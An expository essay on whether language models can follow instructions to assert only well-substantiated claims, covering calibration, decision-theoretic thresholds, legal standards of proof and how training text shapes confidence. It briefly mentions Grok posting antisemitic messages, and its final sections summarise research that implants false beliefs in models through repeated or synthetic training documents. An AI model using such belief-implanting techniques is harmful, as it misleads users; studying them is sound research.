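# Can Language Models Apply an Evidentiary Threshold They Are Told to Use?

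## What the instruction asks a model to do

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that deploy these models, and the people who use them, often tell them to state a claim only if the evidence for it is good enough. An evidentiary threshold is the level of support a claim must reach before the model may assert it.

An instruction can state an evidentiary threshold in words or as a number. In early July 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Willison (2025) reproduced the line in *Grok 4* days later, after Grok had posted a run of antisemitic messages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a numerical version for exam questions, adding a sentence that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", where t is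 a number such as 0.75. With a stated t, the model has to judge only how confident it is in its answer, whereas xAI's wording also leaves it to decide how high the threshold is. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper on the same proposal, acknowledges that users rarely state a number, so in ordinary use thresholds are mostly stated in words.

### Training, prompts and retrieval

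Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability it gives a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. The text contains a great deal of knowledge, but *A practical risk framework for large language model use* also lists errors, biases and outdated information in it. The text has no labels marking which sentences are true, so anything a pretrained model has learned about the support for a claim comes from how people write about that claim.

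In post-training, developers adjust the pretrained model so that it answers questions and follows instructions, typically by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. Without this stage, an instruction like xAI's would have little effect, because the model might continue it with more text of the same sort.

A system prompt is a block of text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes system prompts as the instructions that tell a chatbot how to respond. xAI publishes Grok's. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI says that changing the prompt can alter behaviour quickly without a full update of the model. But an instruction about substantiation supplies no evidence on any particular claim, so it can only change what the model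 does with evidence it already has or goes on to find.

Retrieval can supply more evidence. The model usually runs inside other software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. The harness assembles the prompt and calls outside tools, which may include one that searches the web and adds the resulting pages to the prompt. The model can then estimate support from what it learned in training, from the retrieved pages, or from both. It must still judge the pages, because they may be wrong or may copy one another.

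### Four steps, and a failure at each

Following an evidentiary threshold involves four steps: reading the standard, estimating the support for the claim, comparing the two, and wording the reply. These steps describe the task, and the network may not carry them out separately or in that order.

In an invented case, a user asks whether a ban on wood stoves in the town of Ostrey cut children's asthma admissions by a third, and the system prompt permits only well-substantiated claims. The town's health office got that figure by comparing the winter before the ban with the winter after it. It published the figure in a press release, and forty news sites repeated it. A stove-makers' association objects that the second winter was unusually mild, and no one else has studied the question. A careful reader would probably conclude that the figure has some support but falls well short of "well substantiated".

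The model may go wrong at the first step by reading the phrase too loosely. If it takes "well substantiated" to mean "reported by a published source", the press release is enough, and the model will assert the figure even if it does everything afterwards correctly. Too strict a reading is also a problem, because a model that accepted only repeated controlled trials would have to say nothing about most of public health.

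Suppose instead that the model sensibly interprets the standard as requiring either several independent studies or one strong study that has survived criticism. It still has to estimate how strong the evidence is. If forty articles all derive from one press release, they aren't independent and add almost nothing to it. A model that in effect counts them separately will greatly overestimate the support, and the claim will pass when it should fail.

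The comparison between estimate and threshold can fail even when the model has read the instruction correctly and its estimate is sound. If the threshold is 0.9 and the model, when asked, would give a claim a 0.6 chance of being true, it should not assert the claim. But it will hold back only if the estimate influences its reply, and it may answer directly simply because direct questions usually get direct answers in the text it learned from.

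A model that rightly declines to assert the figure can abstain (decline to answer or to assert the claim), hedge, or make a weaker claim that does meet the threshold. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a date, where "Sometime in autumn" is safer than "September 30". For Ostrey, a suitable reply would be that admissions fell after the ban, according to the town's health office, and that no one has yet ruled out the mild winter as the cause. "The ban cut admissions by a third, although some dispute this" would be a bad reply, because it mentions doubt but still asserts the figure. A bare refusal would also fail the user, because it leaves out the evidence that does exist.

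These failures can all produce nearly the same reply, so a reader who sees only the reply cannot easily tell them apart. They need different remedies, though, because a clearer instruction may correct a misreading of "well substantiated" but will not by itself show the model that forty articles have one origin.

### Measuring confidence

Experiments on these steps need a way to observe the model's estimate. They usually observe its confidence, which is its own estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, and they can read it in two ways.

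One is to use the output probabilities. For a multiple-choice question this can be as simple as the probability that the model gives to the letter B. For a free answer, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, takes the average of the logarithms of the token probabilities:

(1/L) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token L)]

where L is the number of tokens and each probability takes account of the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an average of about −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71. The number belongs to a particular string of words. The same answer may have many possible phrasings that share the probability among them, so a low value can reflect a free choice of words as well as doubt about the fact.

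The other way, verbal report, is to ask the model how sure it is, say on a scale from 0 to 100. This works even when the company running the model does not release its probabilities. But the stated number is also generated text and may not match the probabilities behind the answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats a model's implicit signals of uncertainty separately from its explicit statements.

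A model's confidence can be good or bad in two respects. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates true claims from false ones, whatever the absolute level of that confidence. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, use the psychologists' term for discrimination, metacognitive sensitivity, and point out that a model can be calibrated without discriminating well, or the reverse.

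Ten questions are enough to show this. Imagine three models that each answer all ten and get seven right.

Model A reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets seven of ten right. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. If it is told to answer only when its confidence is above 60%, it answers all ten questions, including the three it gets wrong, and with a threshold of 80% it answers none.

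Model B reports 99% confidence on the seven right answers and 95% on the three wrong ones. Its discrimination is perfect, but it is badly overconfident. A threshold of 97% would remove exactly the three errors, but a user who asks for 90% and reasonably expects about nine in ten answers to be right gets all ten, including the three wrong ones.

Model C is more typical, with confidence of 95, 90, 85, 75, 70, 60 and 40% on the right answers and 78, 45 and 30% on the wrong ones. One common way to score discrimination is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence. Model C orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, or 76%, and Model B orders all 21 correctly. Model A ties on every pair, which counts as 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

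Now give Model C three different thresholds. Coverage, in the table, is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining.

| Answer only if confidence is above | Coverage | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 30% | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The stricter threshold removes the errors but also four correct answers. The ten confidence values have not changed, and Model C still orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, to language models. The theory makes the same distinction between sensitivity, the ability to tell two states apart, and criterion, the point at which an observer chooses to respond. Moving the threshold changes the criterion, so the model asserts more or less,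 but its ability to tell true from false stays the same.

A low error count means little without the model's coverage, the share of questions it answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors.

### Confidence and support

Support is how strongly the available evidence favours a claim, which is different from the model's confidence in it. A model may assign a very high probability to the right capital of a small country but be unable to give any grounds for it, because training can teach the answer without leaving a usable record of its source. If the user asks for a source, the model can generate a citation, but that citation is another prediction and may have played no part in the original answer. A model may also have low confidence in a well-supported claim, such as one backed by a sound study on a retrieved page, because the subject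 is obscure and its training data contained nothing similar.

Cacioli describes the average log-probability of a model's output as a measure of fluency, which reflects the model's general language habits as well as the quality of the answer. A phrase repeated many times can therefore score well partly because it is familiar. In the Ostrey case, forty copies of "cut admissions by a third" could make those words very easy to predict without adding any evidence for the claim.

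The instructions at the start of this section also differ on this point, since xAI's line concerns support and the sentence from Kalai and colleagues concerns confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a variant that tells the model to answer a multiple-choice question only if it is more than T% confident that its answer "will be judged to be correct", and otherwise to ask another model for help. The model's confidence is then about a grader's verdict. These differences hardly matter for a date or a sum, because an answer key exists, the grader follows it, and well-calibrated confidence is a fair stand-in for the strength of the evidence.

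A contested claim is one on which informed parties disagree about the answer, the evidence or the sources that may settle it. Without an agreed list of right answers, no one can check in the usual way whether contested claims held with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. And a model that has to decide whether such a claim is "well substantiated" learned what substantiation looks like from the writings of the disputants, each of whom may regard the other side's sources as worthless. Can a language model in that position apply an evidentiary threshold it is told to use, or does it only assert more or less depending on how the instruction sounds?

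## How strong "adequately supported" is meant to be

The phrase "adequately supported" doesn't specify a number, so a model that follows it needs some way to decide how much support is enough. One method, from decision theory, starts with how bad it would be to be wrong.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

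p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Silence earns nothing, so it is better to answer whenever this average is above zero, which is when

p > L/(1 + L)

When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold rises to 75% when L is 3 and to 90% when L is 9. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gains 0.4 points on average when L is 1. When L is 3, it loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should withhold it.

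*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* bases its exam instructions on this formula. It notes that the right penalty depends on the setting, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every positive L fits that ranking, so a model could follow it with a threshold of 5% or 95%.

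The user may also lose something when the model withholds an answer. If that loss is s points, the threshold falls to (L − s)/(1 + L), which for L = 3 and s = 1 is 50% instead of 75%. Someone in Ostrey who must vote tonight on extending the stove ban loses more from getting no answer than a journalist who can wait a month for better data. "Adequately supported" could therefore reasonably mean different thresholds in two conversations, and the model has to estimate the losses from the information it has about the user's situation.

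### Standards of proof

Courts have long used thresholds stated in words. In American trials, most civil claims need a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is an intermediate standard for matters such as ending parental rights, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, put percentages on these standards and on some that apply before trial. The last column below converts the average percentage for each standard into the penalty L that would produce it.

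| Standard | Judges' average | Standard deviation | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (a brief police stop) | 42.1% | 22.5 | 0.7 |
| Probable cause (an arrest or search) | 49.7% | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 | 2.8 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 | 9.1 |

The figure for reasonable doubt fits the view of the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to convict one innocent person. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* traces the theoretical value of 90% to his ratio, though the formula gives 91% for L = 10. *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* mentions other ratios. John Adams spoke of five guilty people to one innocent when he defended soldiers after the Boston Massacre, which would put the threshold at 83%. Earlier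 writers went as high as 99 to one, which would put it at 99%.

The judges agreed fairly well about the standards that decide trials but much less about the others, so people can evidently apply a phrase every week without assigning it the same number. Their average for probable cause was within five points of their average for preponderance, although the law defines probable cause as the lower standard.

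Numbers may also guide decisions better than definitions do. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a mock-trial experiment in which changing the legal definition of the burden of proof did not affect verdicts, but stating the burden as 51, 71 or 91% led to more acquittals at the higher figures. Other experiments it reviews found that verbal definitions did matter, so the evidence is mixed.

Courts nevertheless resist putting numbers on standards of proof. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a trial judge had told prospective jurors that, on a scale from zero to ten, probable cause was about one, the civil standard just over five and reasonable doubt about seven and a half. The Supreme Court of Nevada reversed the convictions. It called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and warned that any attempt to quantify it might lower the prosecution's burden and was likely to confuse jurors.

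The number itself was surely part of the problem, since 7.5 out of ten corresponds to L = 3 and falls well short of the 90% that judges usually give. But the same court also rejected a comparison in words, reversing convictions in *Collins v. State* (1995) after a judge had described reasonable doubt as "a little stronger than preponderance of the evidence". Nevada law gives juries one definition of reasonable doubt and forbids any other.

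Judges disagree more generally about using numbers in legal decisions. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* quotes Judge Richard Posner, who thought numerical probabilities were useful in gambling and scientific research but unlikely to help a jury deliberate. It also quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who conceded that any percentage would be somewhat arbitrary but thought the gain in uniformity justified using one.

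Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving too fast in bad weather. A stated threshold of 0.75 is a rule, while "adequately supported" is a standard. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes legal standards of reasonableness as a goal for AI behaviour and stresses that they adapt to circumstances while staying consistent with past rulings. But a system prompt seldom comes with past rulings, so the model has much less guidance than a judge.

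A court also has to reach a decision. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, observe that a judge may not declare a matter unclear, so burden-of-proof rules settle cases where the evidence is insufficient. A language model is usually free to leave the matter open. If the threshold is 75% and a claim is 60% likely to be true, neither the claim nor its denial, at 40%, meets the threshold. The model should then assert neither, rather than treat "not adequately supported" as "false".

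### One claim or the whole answer

The Nevada court also worried that jurors might convict if they thought each fact had a 75% chance of being true. Suppose a case depends on two independent facts, each with a probability of 0.7. The probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the case as a whole is less likely than not, even though each fact is probably true. American criminal law guards against this by requiring both the overall certainty of guilt and every element of the offence to meet the standard (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019).

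The gap widens quickly in long answers. Ten independent claims at 0.9 each have only a 35% chance of all being true, and for the whole answer to reach 0.9, each claim would need about 0.99. Real claims are often linked, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Two claims at 0.7 can have a joint probability as high as 0.7, if they are always both true or both false, or as low as 0.4, if they are never both false. In the Ostrey case, "admissions fell by a third" and "the ban caused the fall" are linked because the ban can't have caused a fall that didn't happen.

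An instruction to assert only adequately supported claims most naturally applies to each claim separately. That suits a reader looking up one fact, but a user acting on a conclusion that depends on every step of an argument needs to know how likely it is that all the steps are correct. Applying the threshold to whole answers would strongly favor short ones. Tests built from single facts, such as the 4,326 questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, do not show whether a model applies the threshold to each claim or to the whole answer.

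### Whether support is a probability

The formula assumes that support is a probability and that enough of it justifies an assertion. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (Pawitan, 2022) describes a puzzle for this view that the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. A lottery sells 100 tickets, and one of them will win. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a model with a threshold of 90% may assert of every ticket that it will lose. Together, these assertions contradict the fact that one ticket will win. With a threshold of 99.9%, the same problem arises in a lottery with more tickets.

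Another difficulty is that bare statistics can make a claim more likely than not without justifying a legal finding. Pawitan imagines a place where 60% of self-employed businessmen cheat on their taxes. Mr John is a self-employed businessman there, so on the balance of probability he cheats. But no judge would find against him on that ground, because the same reasoning would condemn every self-employed businessman there. The State would need evidence about him specifically, such as a big house and several new cars on a declared income of $15,000 a year.

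Even a much higher probability may not be enough. In a case that Pawitan takes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a threatening letter has typing flaws that only one typewriter in a million would produce, and the suspect's typewriter produces them. Jurors would still want to know whether he typed the letter and whether he has an alibi. Pawitan argues that their doubt comes from specific evidence they have not seen, so rarer flaws would not remove it.

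In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim, which reflects the balance of the evidence, from its weight, which reflects how much relevant evidence there is. If we know an urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, the probability of drawing white is one half. If we don't know the proportions, the probability may still be one half, but it has less weight. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability. To apply a standard based on both, a model would have to estimate two quantities, which a single confidence score cannot represent. It might decline a claim with a probability of 0.9 because that estimate rested on a single press release.

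An evidentiary threshold can also be defined without numbers. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) treats legal standards as different rules for handling an objection that is itself in doubt. Suppose the only objection to the Ostrey claim is that the second winter was mild, and the evidence about the weather is evenly balanced. Under the rule the paper associates with civil cases, the objection is disregarded because it is unproved, and the claim can be accepted. Under its rule for criminal cases, the objection might still be true, and that doubt is enough for the claim to fail. A model following either rule would have to keep track of which objections are unresolved.

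The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that one must assert only what one knows. This norm explains why a lottery ticket holder, before the draw, can say that the ticket will very probably lose but should not flatly say that it will, since the holder does not know that. It also explains why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion. The norm is very demanding for a model, because only true claims can be known, so no level of confidence guarantees that the model has complied. It is also unclear whether a model knows anything. In a discussion of AI jurors reported by UNC Law, the philosopher Matthew Kotzen said that applying a standard like reasonable doubt requires a system that actually represents the world, and he doubted that language models clearly do.

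Jennifer Lackey proposed a weaker norm in "Norms of Assertion" (2007). It lets a speaker assert a claim she does not believe, as long as it would be reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. In Lackey's best-known example, a creationist teacher tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence favours it, and Lackey holds that the teacher does nothing wrong. Lackey's norm fits a language model better than Williamson's does, because a model could assert a well-supported claim despite low confidence in it, provided the evidence was part of what led to the reply. But the parties to a dispute often disagree about what it is reasonable to believe.

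Defenders of probability have a reply to much of this. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, answers legal scholars who hold that juries compare explanations and do not calculate probabilities. Lazic argues that these are descriptions of the same activity at different levels: comparing explanations is the task, and probability is a way of carrying it out. The argument uses a theorem of the physicist Richard Cox. If degrees of plausibility are numbers that meet some basic demands of consistency, for example that the order in which one considers the evidence makes no difference, then one can rescale them so that they obey the laws of probability. Comparing a prosecution's explanation with a defence's then amounts to computing

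P(prosecution | evidence) / P(defence | evidence) = [P(evidence | prosecution) / P(evidence | defence)] × [P(prosecution) / P(defence)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than the other, and the second measures how much more plausible it was beforehand. Lazic shows how considerations such as simplicity can also affect the comparison. If the defence's story needs six unconnected people to have committed a murder together, its plausibility can drop by some factor even when it fits the evidence equally well.

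A probabilist can treat the earlier puzzles the same way. Each lottery ticket keeps its 99% probability of losing, the claim that they all lose gets 0%, and no contradiction arises until someone turns these probabilities into flat assertions. If the State could easily have examined Mr John's finances but brought no financial evidence to court, that absence is itself evidence, and it lowers the probability of the State's claim against him below 60%.

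This reply shows that a consistent reasoner can express a great deal in probabilities, but not that a high probability is enough for an assertion. Cox's theorem also assumes that all plausibilities fit on one scale, which Keynes denied. In practice, Lazic's ratio can mislead because it compares two named explanations, which may not cover every possibility. Suppose the probability that the stove ban caused the fall in admissions is 0.45, the probability that the mild winter did is 0.05, and unexamined causes share the remaining 0.5. The ban is then nine times as probable as the winter, but still more likely than not to be the wrong explanation. A sensible reading of "adequately supported" probably needs both a probability threshold and some minimum of evidence about the particular claim.

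### How language models read the words

Most of the experimental evidence concerns ordinary probability words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5, to rate eleven such expressions from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do and closely matched their ratings for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models rated the words in between somewhat higher than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which models rated at about 51 and people at 37, though people disagree widely about that word.

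The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. So the better models use probability words fairly consistently, though not quite as people do.

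Asking for an explanation as well as a number usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it also increased the differences between models. When asked to explain its figure for "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes answered near zero, sometimes 50 and at least once 90. Petridis and colleagues used only one wording for the main instruction, so their results do not show how much paraphrasing it would change the answers.

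A model's reading of a probability word can also depend on whether it believes the claim. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker thinks something is likely, possible or doubtful. They then asked how probable the speaker took it to be. When no one could check the statement, such as one about how many pets somebody's boss has, seven of the ten models matched the typical human answer better than individual people did. When the statements were checkable trivia, the six best models rated the same words 7 points higher on average if the statement was true than if it was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference overall.

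If models read instructions in the same way, a word such as "likely" in a system prompt would set a lower standard for claims the model already believes. Interpreting the standard would no longer be separate from estimating the support. This is only a plausible worry, because Belem and colleagues tested reports of a speaker's belief, not instructions. The setting can also affect how models interpret these words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some English probability words but diverged from them when the prompt used gendered roles or a Chinese context.

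Evidence about legal standards is thinner. Abrams and Choi, in *Prose and Cons*, trained a model on 41,332 police stops that attorneys had coded for legality. It identified illegal stops with 88% accuracy, and its confidence was well calibrated. That is a good result for reasonable suspicion, the standard on which the surveyed judges varied most. But the model learned from thousands of labeled stops, so the result is little evidence of how a model would interpret the phrase "reasonable suspicion" alone. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) put language models in the role of jurors and studied bias and emotional persuasion, but did not establish what probability of guilt the models treated the standard as requiring.

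No published experiment seems to have given models several versions of an instruction like "assert only what is adequately supported" and measured the threshold that each version produced. Related work suggests that wording would matter. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgements about the meaning of legal language were unstable when the form of the question changed but its literal content did not. Any such test would also need to repeat each wording many times. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard legal questions to leading models and found that the models sometimes changed their answers about which party should win when given the same question again, even with randomness set as low as possible.

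Agreement between models would not settle what the phrase means either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. The examiners and models agreed where the marking rules covered the point at issue. When the rules did not cover how to interpret an answer, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while the models overwhelmingly chose the one that most of the examiners preferred. A developer who tested "adequately supported" on several models might likewise find them nearly unanimous about a phrase that careful people read in two ways.

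## How training text becomes a sense of support

When a model has no retrieved pages to consult, its estimate of a claim's support has to come from training, and mostly from pretraining.

### From prediction to confidence

For each token, pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Suppose the words "After the ban, asthma admissions in Ostrey" occur in 100 training documents. In 60 of them the next word is "fell", and in the other 40 it is "rose". If the model gives "fell" a probability of q and "rose" the rest, its average penalty is

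−0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6. At q = 0.9 it is 0.98, because the model gets a large penalty on each of the 40 documents that say "rose". Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps that reduce the penalty, so it pushes the probability towards the share of documents that say "fell", whatever happened to admissions.

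A real model's training text seldom repeats the same words 100 times, so the model has to generalise from similar text. Its prediction also depends on everything earlier in the document. A newsletter from the stove-makers' association should make "rose" more likely than a bulletin from the health office does. The probability a pretrained model gives the claim therefore varies with context, including the wording of a question.

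Matching frequencies in this way can produce good calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability whenever it is 70% would reduce the penalty, and training should already have found such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would help. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy corrections, and have only partial theoretical support for this. The model must also be able to predict which answer it will give before it writes the first word, because it can apply the correction only one token at a time.

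To test the idea, the researchers sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. This difference fits the theory, because a model in the middle of a calculation can't yet predict its result.

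These questions had an answer key, and most of the training text presumably agrees with it. On a contested claim, the same process calibrates the model to what people write. If 70% of the documents take one side, the best prediction is a 70% chance that the next document will take that side too, but 70% may be a poor estimate of the chance that the side is right.

### Facts that appear only once

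Calibration of this kind has a cost even when every sentence in the training text is true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so that no pattern lets the model work out one birthday from the rest. It also assumes that there is only one way to write each answer, and that "I don't know" always counts as valid. Let s be the fraction of the N training examples that are singletons, meaning facts that the text gives exactly once. Then, with at least 99% probability,

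error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday) and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The paper concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in its training data, perhaps in a single obituary, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure leaves out the formula's correction terms. When they are included, the minimum for a perfectly calibrated model falls to 18% with 100 million training examples and 8% with a million.

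The theorem uses singletons because of an estimator Alan Turing devised. The share of items that appear once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If many birthdays appear once, many others don't appear at all, and a calibrated model will supply plausible dates for those. The model can therefore get the birthdays it saw once right without contradicting the theorem. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the training text, and δ would be large. According to the paper, a model that has learned not to make things up should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense.

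Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. But the theorem counts mentions whether or not they are independent, which does no harm when all the text is true. In the Ostrey case, the fall of a third appears in forty articles, so a model is unlikely to misstate that claim. It would be more likely to misstate the findings of a careful study that refuted the claim in one obscure journal.

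### When the text contains right and wrong answers

Real training text contradicts itself. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether next-token training favours the correct answer when the wrong one is equally common. The training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each solved once correctly and once with an error. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on separate versions of this text. The errors were random in one version and coherent in another, meaning that the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule.

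The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution, and it is biased. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among ten possible errors. The correct solution then beats any one error by 50% to 5%, although the model has no overall preference for it. Krestnikov instead added up every error that the problem generator could have produced:

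share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error n)]

Each problem appears once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduces these frequencies has a share of 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share for the correct solution | Random errors: correct solution beats the one error in the text | Coherent errors: share for the correct solution |
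|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, only the largest of these models preferred the correct solution, and by much less than the usual test suggests. The low shares for the smaller models are partly an artefact, because small models assign some probability to solutions that never occurred. Even on a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability.

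With coherent errors, no model preferred the correct solution overall. Models chose it slightly less than 50% of the time because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, they chose the correct one 46.7 to 49.3% of the time. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, preferring the correct solution 54.5 to 56.8% of the time against random errors and about 50% against coherent ones.

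There were exceptions in both directions. One false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. The 86-million-parameter model favored the correct solution over this one at 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. In another experiment, a digit in the problem determined which of ten errors appeared, a pattern that the larger models could learn. The correct solution's share fell to 43–45%. In a direct comparison at 474 million parameters, it still beat the particular error in the text, with 65.1%. The low share may therefore reflect less confidence in the correct answer rather than a preference for the false one.

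An earlier version of the paper argued that compression explained the results, because a model can store one true rule compactly but has to memorise random errors one at a time. Krestnikov has withdrawn the two main experiments as evidence for this. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success against a single error from 47 to 79%, but its share against all possible errors stayed at 48%. In the other, the false rule required the model to store more and more constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one error in the text rose from 55.6 to 71.8%, but its share against all possible errors gradually fell to 51.3%. Krestnikov also dropped the claims that the preference for correct answers exists at every size and that coherent errors push it below chance, and now treats compression only as a motivation for the work.

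Frequency had a large effect. When coherent false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20, in 90%. The usual test is fair here because a single false rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.

These results are only loosely relevant to disputed public claims, because mathematical problems have provable answers and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. The test closest to ordinary text used Wikipedia paragraphs with names replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs.

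A large model might do better on real disputes. A false rule in a small mathematical corpus conflicts only with the correct solutions, whereas a false account of the Ostrey admissions could conflict with weather records, hospital budgets and figures from nearby towns. But the parties to a public dispute usually repeat a consistent story rather than make random errors. When the errors in their training text were consistent, these models showed no preference for the truth and followed the majority. Next-token training alone may therefore not settle such disputes correctly.

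### Repetition and copies

Repetition can also displace facts a model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-known facts. They varied how much of the text gave a false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The models preferred the false answer 5 to 9% of the time when 10% of the text was false, 27 to 33% when 50% was false, and over 55% when 90% or more was false.

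As the amount of false text increased, the share of replies that matched neither the true answer nor the false one stayed at roughly 25 to 35%. The models mostly moved from the true answer to the false one, with little sign of growing hesitation. An evidentiary threshold works only if confidence drops when the evidence conflicts. The share of "neither" replies is a crude measure of hesitation, though, because it includes irrelevant replies as well as doubtful ones.

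Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, provide evidence on how training on copies affects a model. They generated news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that supported a false claim, for example that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with ordinary web text. When they used 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead, the model answered direct questions about the claim in much the same way. Greater variety mainly made the model more likely to apply the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. For the more plausible claims, repeating far fewer distinct documents also worked nearly as well.

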